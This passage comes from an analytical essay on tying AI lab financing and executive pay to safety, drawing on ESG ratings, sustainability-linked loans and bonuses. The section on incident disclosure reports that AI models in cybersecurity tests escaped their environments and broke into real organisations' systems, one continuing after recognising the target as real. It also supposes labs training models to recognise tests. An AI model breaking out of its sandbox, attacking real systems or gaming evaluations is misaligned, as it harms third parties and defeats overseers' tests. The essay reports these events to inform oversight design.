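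Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. Experts who already think well of a lab could show the same bias. When raters disagree, a company gets mixed signals about which improvements investors will reward, so it has less reason to make any.

Noisy ratings can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of an ESG score, but that raters also pick up something real in common. Averaging several ratings brings it out. If *s* is the fraction of the variation in one rating that is signal, and the raters make independent errors, the fraction in an average of *n* ratings is:

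ns / (1 + (n − 1)s)

With *s* at 0.4, averaging six ratings doubles the fraction to 0.8. Averaging AI safety ratings would help less because the raters use much of the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence behind them from SaferAI, which publishes its own ratings. If a lab misled one of these raters, it would probably mislead the other.

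### What a price on incidents would do to disclosure

Incidents are useful for measuring safety because they are real events, but the lab may be the only one that knows about them, as a case from July 2026 illustrates.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity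 tests on the day the review began, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

Even the number of incidents is debatable. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a public incident database, treats the breaches as one event. Anthropic counts three incidents, and there were six runs. At $90 million each, the charge could be $90 million, $270 million or $540 million. A simple count would also penalise a lab for running more tests, while a lab could lower its rate per test by adding thousands of harmless tests.

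A count also gives every incident the same weight, although some were more alarming than others. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after identifying the target as real. In another, a newer research model stopped once it identified what it had broken into.

The more serious problem is that the charge discourages labs from looking for incidents. Suppose a lab has three incidents in its records, each carrying a $90 million charge, and there is a 10% chance that an outsider would ever discover them. Finding and reporting them would cost the lab $270 million, compared with an average of $27 million if it left the records alone.

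The lender could add a penalty for incidents that the lab hides. If *F* is the ordinary charge and *d* is the chance of discovery by an outsider, reporting is cheaper only if the penalty is greater than:

F × (1 − d) / d

In this example, the penalty would have to exceed $2.43 billion, nine times the ordinary charge. If it applied only to incidents the lab knew about, it would give the lab another reason not to search for incidents.

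Even with an incident charge, Anthropic would have had good reasons to review its runs. OpenAI's disclosure had made the danger obvious, and an open internet connection could have led to worse breaches. The charge might not have stopped the review, but it would have given Anthropic a reason to search fewer runs, to treat all six as a single incident or blame Irregular, and to have its lawyers settle these questions before it published anything.

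A better contract would charge for secrecy. The lab could pay nothing extra for an incident it found and reported within a few days, and a higher rate if it refused to let an outside reviewer search its records. Anthropic would have done well under these terms. It was also discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

This would largely remove the reward for not looking for problems, but the rate would not reflect how dangerous a lab is. A reckless lab with open records would pay the same rate as a careful one. The lender would have to use the reviewer's findings in some other way, such as requiring repairs, because charging more for bad findings would again reward labs for not looking. The contract also couldn't stop shareholders from selling when they read about an incident.

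The reviewer would also need to be free to report what it found. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A lender could ask for the reviewer's full report as a condition of the loan, even if the public never saw it.

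### Whether lenders need a perfect metric

Lenders already use imperfect measures to price loans. Banks make money by using credit scores, even though a score doesn't predict whether a particular borrower will lose their job. Lenders could reasonably argue that using a rough safety metric is better than ignoring safety altogether.

An inaccurate safety test weakens a lab's incentive to be careful but doesn't reverse it, as long as the errors are outside the lab's control. Suppose a lab pays $90 million if it fails a test that a careful lab fails 20% of the time and a careless one 60%. The careful lab expects to pay $18 million and the careless one $54 million. Carelessness therefore adds $36 million to the expected payment, compared with $90 million under a perfect test.

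Now suppose the careless lab trains its model to recognise the test, so that it fails only 10% of the time. The lab then expects to pay $9 million, half as much as the careful lab. Using the metric is then worse than having no metric, because it makes the more dangerous lab cheaper to finance.

Lenders also need to be able to check whether their risk estimates were right. Berg and colleagues attribute the close agreement between credit ratings partly to a fairly clear definition of default and a century of work on accounting standards. Defaults are also common enough for a bank to check its forecasts against them. Lenders might be able to do the same with ordinary AI failures, such as leaks of customer data or agents that delete files. If a rating predicted these well for a few years, a lender could justify using it to price loans. That record would be much weaker evidence that the rating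 predicted catastrophes.

A bigger charge doesn't solve the problem, because it increases the incentive to cheat. Training a model to pass a test costs a lab about the same whether failure costs $9 million or $900 million. A discount of five basis points is probably too small to be worth gaming the test for, but if the discount were large enough to cover the month's delay in the earlier example, $550 million a year would depend on the result.

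## What loans and bonds tied to sustainability targets changed

Sustainability-linked loans, and the bonds based on them, are the closest existing model for a safety-linked loan to an AI lab. Companies have taken out these loans for about a decade. The borrower can spend the money on anything, but its interest rate depends partly on whether it meets targets such as cutting carbon emissions or workplace injuries. Most studies find that the companies taking these loans already had better records than other companies and did not clearly improve afterwards.

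### How the contract works

The loan industry's trade associations published voluntary guidelines in 2019 and revised them in March 2025. Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, set out their five parts, which work as steps:

1. The borrower and its lenders choose an indicator that matters to the business, such as the carbon dioxide a power company emits per unit of electricity.
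2. They set a target and a deadline, using the borrower's past results or its competitors' as a benchmark.
3. They write into the contract how far the interest rate will move if the borrower meets or misses the target.
4. The borrower reports its progress to the lenders every year.
5. An independent reviewer checks the figures.

Crown Holdings, a packaging company, took out such a loan in 2019, with the bank BNP Paribas overseeing the terms. Each step in Crown's ESG rating from the research firm Sustainalytics moved the interest rate by 2.5 basis points. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares this with a 2020 credit line for the computer maker HP, whose rate would rise by 12.5 basis points, five times as much, if HP's credit rating fell one notch.

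Borrowers and lenders can choose almost any indicator. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, agreed to three targets covering employee safety and greenhouse gases. The asset manager BlackRock tied a $4.4 billion credit line to the diversity of its staff.

The adjustments to borrowing costs are usually tiny. In 2021, Bloomberg reviewed 77 loans and credit lines with sustainability terms. About 40% of the borrowers would pay five basis points less if they met their targets and five more if they missed them. Only two agreed to ten basis points either way, and more than a quarter agreed to just one. Many of the contracts were revolving credit lines, which companies often keep for emergencies and leave unused for years. On an unused line, the adjustment was one basis point at most, and sometimes nothing. George Serafeim of Harvard Business School told Bloomberg that the terms seemed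 "more a symbolic gesture" than a serious attempt to price climate risk.

Borrowers often divide even these small sums among several targets. GlobalCapital's *How sustainability-linked loans went wrong* reports that five indicators is common and that nearly all borrowers keep the details private. If five targets share a five-basis-point adjustment equally, missing one of them on a $1 billion loan costs the borrower $100,000 a year.

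Loans tied to sustainability targets grew from 0.11% of corporate lending in 2016 to 9.75% in 2021, then fell to 3.76% in 2024. Du and colleagues think a likely reason for the decline is suspicion of greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental efforts.

### Whether borrowers improved

A company that takes a sustainability-linked loan and then cuts its emissions may have been planning to cut them anyway. If companies with good records are more likely to take the loans, borrowers will look better than other companies even if the loans do nothing. Researchers call this selection. To separate selection from the effect of the loan, they compare each borrower with similar companies that took ordinary loans, before and after the loan.

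Kim and colleagues examined 1,831 sustainability-linked loans made from 2016 to 2021. They searched loan databases, press coverage and company reports for a measurable indicator tied to the interest rate, and found none for 37% of the loans. They compared the 451 borrowers for which they had ESG scores with 20,232 companies that had never taken such a loan. They then repeated the analysis after pairing each borrower with a company in the same country and industry that had a similar size, debt, profitability and ESG score, and similar recent trends in each.

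| Result in the April 2025 version | Borrowers with a public indicator | Borrowers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the sample | 1,150 | 681 |
| ESG score after the loan, relative to other companies | No change or a slight rise | Fell by 1.8 to 3 points |
| Direct emissions per dollar of revenue, relative to similar companies | No clear change | Rose |
| Extra cost of borrowing, including fees | 8 to 13 basis points | 16 to 18 basis points |
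| Fraction of credit lines in use before the loan | Similar to matched companies | 9%, against 23% at matched companies |

Companies that made their indicators public and companies that kept them private both had better ESG scores than other companies before they borrowed, which is evidence that companies with good records were more likely to take these loans. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies with public indicators used the loans to certify a good record, while many of the others used the label as a substitute for effort. But the companies chose whether to disclose their terms, and one that expected its record to get worse had a good reason to keep its targets private. The expected decline may therefore have led to the secrecy, rather than the secrecy causing the decline.

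A company with a public indicator paid at least eight basis points more than it would have on a similar ordinary loan, mostly in fees. The usual discount of five basis points for meeting every target would not have covered that extra cost, which suggests that borrowers were not taking these loans to save money. They presumably benefited in reputation, and share prices did react more favourably to loans with public terms.

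Du and colleagues studied how banks select borrowers for sustainability-linked loans, using 5,600 loans made between 2016 and 2024. They compared the borrowers with companies in the same country and industry that took ordinary loans in the same year. Banks gave sustainability-linked loans to financially safer companies, which later defaulted less often. But the difference in defaults disappeared once the researchers accounted for each company's credit rating three months before the loan. This is good evidence that banks chose borrowers who were already likely to repay. It is weaker evidence about whether the loans reduced pollution, since the targets were never meant to prevent defaults.

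One of their main findings changed between drafts. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 draft in which banks attracted more deposits after making these loans. In the March 2026 version, which has a new title, their deposits grew more slowly on average than other banks' did. Banks that made the loans early gained deposits, while those that made them later lost out. A bank that offered safety-linked loans mainly for publicity might likewise lose interest once the public became sceptical.

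A few studies do find improvement. Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova found that European companies' ESG scores rose after the companies took sustainability-linked loans. According to Du and colleagues, Carrizosa and Ghosh studied reporting and audit requirements in American contracts and found that some designs led to real progress and others to superficial compliance. Making the indicator public doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because Auzepy and colleagues found no improvement even when they could identify the indicator. One possible reason, according to Aleszczyk and colleagues, is that the contracts typically use weak targets and indicators that matter little to the business.

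*Do sustainable loans deliver?* (De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of contract designs. It follows borrowers for up to three years after loans made between 2018 and 2022. Its main emissions sample had 3,633 ordinary loans, 196 sustainability-linked loans and 30 green loans, which a company may spend only on environmental projects. Green loans were associated with large falls in carbon dioxide emissions after two and three years, but sustainability-linked loans were not associated with any clear fall, even when the contract had a measurable and public environmental target.

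After three years, borrowers with such a public target did have higher environmental ratings, by about eight points on a 100-point scale, relative to other sustainability-linked borrowers. A company can evidently improve its rating without a detectable fall in its emissions. Some of the improvement may be real, because the ratings cover more than carbon dioxide, but a lender who relied on them could reward a company that was emitting as much as before.

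The green loan result rests on only 30 loans, and de Novellis and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the loans caused the difference. Companies with a clean project ready to build are also the most likely to ask for a green loan. The equivalent for a lab would be a loan it could spend only on safety testing or security. But Kölbel and Lambillon point out in a January 2022 draft of their bond study, *Who pays for sustainability?*, that a company can use green finance for projects it would have paid for anyway and spend the freed money on polluting ones. A lab could likewise use the loan for safety work already in its budget and spend the freed money on more chips for training.

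### How lenders respond after an accident

Lenders can also react to environmental risk through the ordinary terms of a loan. *Environmental Incidents and Sustainability Pricing Provisions* (Nguyen and Uzonwanne, 2024) examined 6,047 loans to 608 American borrowers between 2017 and 2022. The researchers identified oil spills, pollution and other incidents from news coverage and other outside reports, excluding companies' own disclosures. They estimated how a borrower's loan terms changed in the year after an incident, allowing for fixed differences between borrowers and between lenders, and for changes in lending from year to year.

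After an incident, lenders were 11 percentage points less likely to include sustainability pricing, 18 points more likely to require financial covenants, and 7 points more likely to demand collateral. They also charged spreads that were 18% higher. The typical spread in the sample was about 180 basis points, so the increase is roughly 33 basis points, more than six times the usual adjustment in a sustainability-linked loan.

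The 11-point fall is hard to take literally because only 3.3% of the loans had sustainability pricing. The direction is more believable than the size, and it fits the evidence that loans with such pricing mostly go to companies with good records. Borrowers that have just had an accident have the most to fix, but lenders were less likely to offer them pricing that rewards improvement.

Lenders therefore respond more strongly through ordinary credit terms, at least in money. A lender can charge more after an oil spill without using a safety metric if it believes that fines, clean-up costs or lost customers will make the loan less likely to be repaid. Lenders also raised rates and asked for more collateral after social and governance incidents, which may be closer to an AI accident than pollution is. A lab that had a serious accident could reasonably expect the same treatment.

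But lenders respond this way only after the harm, when the company borrows again, and only to losses the borrower is likely to bear. The covenants they added concerned the company's finances, not its pollution. Nguyen and Uzonwanne did not test whether borrowers became more careful afterwards, and the research on costlier capital described earlier suggests some may pollute more.

Sustainability pricing was 16 percentage points more likely when at least one institutional investor, such as a mutual fund or hedge fund, took part in the loan. When such investors joined a loan to a company with a recent incident, the loan tended to have a lower interest rate, fewer covenants and fewer demands for collateral. Nguyen and Uzonwanne suspect that banks add the sustainability terms to attract these buyers. A bank that expects to sell its loan to a lab would similarly have more reason to make the lab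 look safe than to check whether it is.

### Why larger penalties on bonds still had little force

Sustainability-linked bonds usually carry a bigger penalty than the loans. If the company misses its target, the interest rate most often rises by 25 basis points, an increase called a step-up. Few of the bonds offer a reward for meeting the target.

In the December 2022 version of their study, Kölbel and Lambillon matched 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. The sustainability-linked bonds paid nine basis points less interest on average, though this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for market interest rates and credit conditions when each bond was issued, they estimated the difference at about 22 basis points. They found a clear interest saving for bonds issued in 2021 but none for those issued in the first half of 2022.

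Using the simple nine-point difference, they estimate that the average company saved $7.1 million over the life of its bond and would have to pay at most $4.1 million if it missed every target. It could therefore miss them all and still gain $3 million. However, savings exceeded the maximum penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds, so the average gain came from large gains on a minority of bonds.

The January draft used 102 pairs and found a larger discount, 29 basis points. It also suggested that investors accepted lower interest in return for a bigger penalty, as if paying for a stronger incentive. That relationship disappeared once the sample included more bonds. The discount was about 30 basis points larger on a company's first sustainability-linked bond than on its later ones, which suggests that investors were paying for the announcement more than for the terms.

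Lefournier, in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, argues that these bonds should have the same overall yield as ordinary ones, and in practice do. In his analysis, changing the step-up cannot lower a company's cost of capital by much. Three numbers determine how much the penalty is worth over the life of a bond:

average yearly penalty = step-up × (years it applies ÷ life of the bond) × chance of missing the target

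The average bond in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample lasted 7.1 years, and the higher rate could apply for only the last three. A step-up of 25 basis points therefore averages about 11 basis points a year over the bond's life if the company is certain to miss its target, and about five if it has an even chance. The cement company Holcim agreed to a step-up of 75 basis points on a bond issued in 2020 and due in 2031, but its emissions target was for 2030, so it would pay the higher rate for about a year at most.

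The best-known test of a penalty came from Enel, an Italian power company and the largest corporate issuer of these bonds. It had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity by the end of 2023. Enel's *Sustainability-linked financing report* gives the 2022 figure as 229 grams, so Enel needed a 35% cut in a year. In October 2023, Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that analysts thought Enel was very unlikely to meet the target, because changes in European energy policy had delayed the closure of coal plants.

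Enel missed its sustainability target and raised the interest on ten bonds by 25 basis points in April 2024. IEEFA, an energy research institute, estimated the cost at roughly €25 million a year, about 1% of Enel's interest bill and 0.1% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Enel had calculated that a miss would cost about €80 million over the lifetime of the bonds, according to S&P Global (2023).

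Enel had also tied a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the interest rate on it rose by only five basis points, or €6.75 million a year if Enel had borrowed the full amount. The credit line was the first sustainability-linked loan known to have triggered a penalty, although the terms of most of these loans are private.

The contracts worked as written. Enel had a public, measurable target, published the result, and paid the penalty. A vaguer target might have let the company blame the energy crisis. But the penalty was too small to much affect how long a company of Enel's size ran its coal plants. No one can tell from this one case whether Enel would have missed the target by more without the penalty.

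Bondholders benefited when Enel missed a sustainability target and had to pay them more interest. On the day Enel announced the increase, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond without the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Some analysts welcomed the payment as proof that companies could set ambitious targets and pay for missing them. IPE, a publication for pension investors, quoted one investor who worried that such events could weaken companies' motivation to improve.

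### What a safety-linked loan to a lab would need

The penalty would have to be much larger than those on existing loans and bonds. Ignoring any damage to its reputation, a lab has a financial reason to meet a target only if the step-up is at least:

cost of meeting the target ÷ (debt × years the higher rate applies × fall in the chance of missing it)

In the earlier example, a lab with $36 billion of debt lost $550 million by delaying a model for a month and paying for more tests. Suppose this reduced its chance of missing a safety target from 60% to 20%. To offset the loss, the step-up would have to be about 127 basis points if the higher rate applied for three years, or about 382 if it applied for only one. The lender should therefore check the target early in the loan, preferably before each major release, instead of waiting until the debt is almost due.

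The lab must also be unable to avoid the charge. About two-thirds of sustainability-linked bonds, by value, allowed the company to repay early and so avoid some or all of the higher interest. A safety-linked loan could require the lab to pay the remaining penalty if it repaid early after missing a target. On a credit line, the charge should apply to the full credit limit, including any amount the lab hasn't borrowed.

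The target should require the lab to do something it would not otherwise do. The lender could measure the lab's performance before agreeing the loan and set a target that the lab would probably miss if it changed nothing. Otherwise the loan would only show that the lab already had a good record, as many sustainability-linked loans seem to do for their borrowers.

One or two indicators would be better than five, provided they met the requirements for AI metrics set out earlier. The lender should avoid a general rating, since a company can improve its rating while the harm continues. The contract should name the outside reviewer, treat a missing result as a failure, and state in advance which excuses count. Enel's coal plants emitted carbon whether or not Enel was to blame for the energy crisis, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a competitor had forced the lab to hurry.

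The lab and its lenders should publish the indicator, the target and the size of the penalty. The reviewer could keep confidential any details that would help an attacker. Publication doesn't guarantee improvement, but it would let customers, journalists and shareholders see whether the lab had missed the target, and the damage to its reputation could cost more than the extra interest.

Lenders should keep a substantial part of the loan without a supplier's guarantee, so that they would lose money if the lab had a serious accident. But they should not profit much from a missed target. Part of the extra interest could go into an account that the lab could use only to fix the problem, under the reviewer's supervision. The contract would have to require this spending to come on top of the lab's existing safety budget.

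These terms are much stricter than those most companies have accepted voluntarily, and the labs with the most to fix would probably borrow elsewhere. The terms would change what those labs do only if they came from a lender or supplier the labs could not easily replace.

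## What tying executive pay to safety or to debt changed

A lab's executives may hardly notice a safety price that falls on the company. If Anthropic saved $18 million a year through a five-basis-point discount on $36 billion of debt, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would gain about $240,000 through his shares. A board can give executives a more personal stake by paying them a bonus for meeting a safety target, or by deferring part of their pay so that they lose it if the company fails. Many companies have tried safety bonuses, but the bonuses are usually small and the targets can miss the worst dangers. Companies that defer pay tend to be more cautious, though deferred pay gives executives a reason to protect lenders rather than the public.

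### Bonuses for social and environmental goals

Most of the research on such bonuses covers ESG goals in general, of which safety is only one. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined 97 companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest American companies. Of these, 52.6% used ESG goals to set their chief executive's pay for 2020, according to Conversable Economist's *Qualms about linking executive pay to social goals* (2023). Many did not disclose how much of the pay depended on these goals, and those that did usually gave them a small weight. If ESG goals decide 3% of a chief executive's $20 million pay, only $600,000 depends on them.

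Bebchuk and Tallarita object to these goals for two main reasons. The goals cover only a few of the things that matter to employees, customers and neighbours, so an executive may neglect the rest. For example, a lab that paid its managers for blocking harmful requests might spend less on stopping thieves from copying its models. Outsiders also can't usually tell whether a goal was hard to meet, so a friendly board can use it as an excuse to pay more. Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans* reports a rebuttal by Ira Kay, the founder of a pay consultancy, who argues that boards adopt these goals because investors press for them and because companies need the support of employees and customers to survive.

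The results are better than this criticism might suggest. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied several thousand listed companies in 21 countries. By 2021, 38% of these companies used ESG goals in executive pay. The researchers found that companies that adopted the goals improved on important ESG measures but not in financial performance. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of the research, reports that companies with climate goals in their pay plans later emitted less.

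That is a better record than sustainability-linked loans have, but selection could again explain part of it. Cohen and colleagues also found that companies with ESG pay tended to be those where large investors were voting, trading and pressing managers on ESG issues. Those investors may have caused both the bonus and the improvement.

Executive pay may also affect how investors react to a costly promise. *Feet to the Fire* describes research by Desai, Lam and colleagues on oil and gas companies whose shares fell when they adopted targets for cutting carbon emissions. The shares fell less when the company also tied executives' pay to the target. For a lab worth $2 trillion, a slightly smaller fall in its share price after a safety commitment could be worth more than any loan discount.

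### Bonuses for safety

The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, even though an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig that April killed 11 workers, nine of them its own employees. The following year, it told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety. Its bonus formula used injury statistics for the whole company, and good results elsewhere outweighed the disaster. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. A lab that paid bonuses for a low rate of ordinary incidents could likewise reward its executives for safety in a year when it had a disaster.

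Boeing's bonus plan already included safety when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. At the time, 75% of the annual bonus depended on financial results and 25% on operating goals that included quality and safety. Two months later, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% in its commercial aircraft division. The defence and services divisions kept the 75–25 split, but their 25% now depended only on safety and quality. The changes applied to more than 100,000 non-union employees, not just top executives.

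Boeing's manufacturing later improved enough for the Federal Aviation Administration to raise its limit on 737 production from 38 aircraft a month to 42. But the limit had removed much of the reward for hurrying, and the regulator had also increased its inspections. Because these measures overlapped with the new bonuses, we cannot tell how much the bonuses contributed to the improvement.

Microsoft's scheme is the closer model for a lab because it concerns cybersecurity. After Chinese hackers read American officials' emails, a US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then told Congress that one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security. Directors would judge each leader's work on security instead of applying a formula. The resulting score is harder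 to game than a count of incidents, but it relies on directors being willing to give colleagues low scores.

Chief executive Satya Nadella had already asked the board to reduce his cash bonus over security for the year to June 2024, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. His case illustrates how little a cash bonus can matter to an executive with large share awards. In July 2025, a year after the new scheme began, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. That failure doesn't prove that the scheme was useless, since much of the code was written years before it.

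### Pay that executives lose if the company fails

A chief executive's pension or deferred salary is often only a promise from the company. If the company goes bankrupt, the executive has to wait for payment with other creditors who hold no collateral, and may get little. Economists call such pay inside debt, because an insider is in effect lending to the company. It should make the executive less tempted to gamble with lenders' money.

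In the earlier example of a lab with $40 billion of debt, a hasty release gained shareholders $10 billion on average and cost lenders $15 billion. A chief executive who owned 1% of the shares would gain $100 million from haste. If the lab also owed her 1% of its debt, she would lose $150 million on that, and would be $50 million worse off overall. Jensen and Meckling pointed out in 1976 that a manager with equal fractions of a company's shares and debt gains nothing by moving risk from one to the other. Researchers compare the two with a ratio:

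k = (executive's inside debt ÷ value of executive's shares) / (company's debt ÷ value of all its shares)

When *k* is below 1, the executive's interests are closer to the shareholders'. When it is above 1, they are closer to the lenders'.

Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, studied chief executives' pensions at 237 large American companies. The yearly increase in the pension made up about 10% of total pay, and about 13% for executives aged 61 to 65. Executives with more inside debt, such as pensions, relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively and kept them further from default. But this may be because cautious companies are more likely to offer good pensions, or to attract executives who want them.

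A change in American disclosure rules in early 2007 provided a cleaner test of what investors believe. Companies had to reveal for the first time the full size of their executives' pensions and deferred pay. Wei and Yermack (2011), in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, found that when a company revealed a large amount, its bonds rose, its shares fell and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected the chief executive to take fewer risks. Shareholders lost more than bondholders gained, so investors did not regard this as good for the company as a whole.

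*Seeking Safety* (Cassell, Huang and colleagues, 2012) found that companies whose chief executives had more inside debt also spent less on research and development. Shareholders in most industries would worry about that, but at a frontier lab it might be one of the intended effects, unless managers cut safety research instead.

Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) studied inside debt in banking, where a failure also harms people outside the company. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis* covered 371 American bank holding companies. Banks whose chief executives had more inside debt relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the financial crisis. Again, the banks had chosen their own pay, and a bank with a cautious board might have both deferred more pay and made fewer bad loans.

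Large shareholdings did not have the same effect. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) studied nearly 100 large American banks. The average chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, so a bank's collapse would cost its chief executive far more than a lost bonus. Yet the banks whose chief executives' interests were best aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. Bigger cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse results.

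The two findings are compatible. Inside debt, unlike shares, makes an executive bear part of the lenders' losses. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that the chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and that many lost fortunes. Apparently they did not expect the crisis. If so, a different pay plan would have helped only by making them look harder for risks. Founders who are sure that their next model is safe would be similarly hard to influence.

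In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and that their counterparts at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. The executives lost a great deal when their banks collapsed, but they kept the money they had already taken out.

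### What Anthropic's executives stand to gain or lose

None of the executive pay terms reported in the press from Anthropic's prospectus depends on safety. The company mainly pays its leaders in shares that they receive over time, to keep them and align their interests with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). The performance condition on some awards was completing the registration for the stock market listing. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic can reclaim pay after correcting its financial accounts, but the coverage mentions no equivalent for a safety failure.

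Amodei had about 237 million shares after the offering, including options and shares he has yet to receive, according to Financial Express. At the opening price of $111.50, his 1.3% stake was worth roughly $26.5 billion. His salary is $1.38 million a year. Suppose the board offered him a safety bonus equal to a year's salary if he delayed a model for a month of extra testing. The delay would cost the lab $550 million, as in the earlier example.

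| Event | Effect on Amodei's wealth |
|---|---|
| He earns the safety bonus | Gains $1.4 million |
| The share price falls by exactly the cost of the delay | Loses $7 million |
| Investors dislike the delay and the shares fall 1% | Loses $265 million |
| A serious accident halves the share price | Loses $13.2 billion |

The bonus covers about a fifth of his share of the cost of the delay, and a fall of one cent in the share price would more than cancel it. His shareholding already gives him a much stronger reason to avoid an accident. Even without the bonus, he would gain from the delay if it made the share price more than about 0.06 percentage points less likely to halve. But this calculation includes only the harm that reaches Anthropic's shareholders.

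Amodei may not count all his shares as his own, because he and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026). If he counted only the fifth he will keep, his share of the delay's cost would fall to about $1.5 million, and the bonus would nearly cover it. But a 1% fall in the share price would still cost him $53 million on that fifth, and he has more to lose if he cares about the charities he plans to support.

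A safety condition on new share awards would be a stronger incentive than one on a cash bonus. Financial Express reports that in 2026 Anthropic promised Amodei about 2.9 million shares in two awards, on top of options. The shares were worth about $325 million when trading opened. If a tenth of them had depended on an outside safety audit, he would have had about $32 million at stake, more than four times his share of the cost of the delay. He would also have had more reason to influence the audit, so the auditor would need strong protection from him.

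A founder would need a very large amount of inside debt to balance his shares. Anthropic's chip financing and convertible notes equal at most about 7% of its market value, so Amodei would need roughly $1.9 billion of deferred pay to bring *k* up to 1. The only retirement benefit reported for him in 2025 was a $14,000 contribution to a savings plan, and American law keeps such plans separate from the employer's assets. His inside debt therefore appears to be close to zero.

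Deferred pay could help protect people outside the company, but only if they could sue. Victims who won damages from a bankrupt lab would become creditors alongside its executives, and their claims would reduce what the executives recovered. A board could avoid relying on the courts by cancelling deferred pay after a serious accident, whether or not the lab went bankrupt. It could also require founders to keep most of their shares for several years after a major release. Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for $280 million. That was only 1.4% of Amodei's holding, but the founders will keep the money even if Anthropic later has an accident.

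The directors who might introduce such terms also have a financial interest in the share price. Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan chairs Anthropic's compensation committee, according to Financial Express, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists him as one of two members of the company's safety and risk committee. He is therefore well placed to use safety findings when setting pay, but he also has about 176,000 Anthropic shares, worth nearly $20 million at the opening price. From 2027, outside directors will receive about three-quarters of their basic pay in shares. By contrast, the chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, receives a fixed fee.

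### OpenAI and the staff who test models

Two brief web searches found no OpenAI statement linking pay to safety. OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish its executives' bonus terms.

Sam Altman's position is very different from Amodei's because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. He has only a tiny indirect interest through an old investment with the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. A higher cost of capital or a fall in the share price after a delay would barely affect his wealth. Altman says he would let the shares fall if profit conflicted with OpenAI's mission. He also says that there is nothing more he wants to buy and that he works because the job is interesting and has impact, so a safety bonus might not influence him much either.

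Sam Altman now regrets not taking shares in OpenAI, because he thinks people distrust a chief executive whose motives they can't understand. OpenAI has shown that a lab can race to release models even when its leader owns little of it, so removing a founder's shares is not enough to remove that pressure.

Most of OpenAI's staff have a direct interest in its value. They reportedly owned about 26% of the company before its latest large funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff with valuable shares joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed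 Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The dismissal threatened the value of those shares, though many staff may have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board was wrong.

Equity pay matters most for the people whose job is to find reasons not to release a model. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who leads its work on severe AI risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. If that person recommended a delay and OpenAI's value fell, they would lose money. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes paying such staff only in cash. One reader objected that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash. That is a reasonable objection for a whole workforce, but a lab has relatively few risk evaluators, and Anthropic has ample cash. With cash pay, advising against a release wouldn't reduce the value of an evaluator's own pay,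 though they could still be sacked or ignored.

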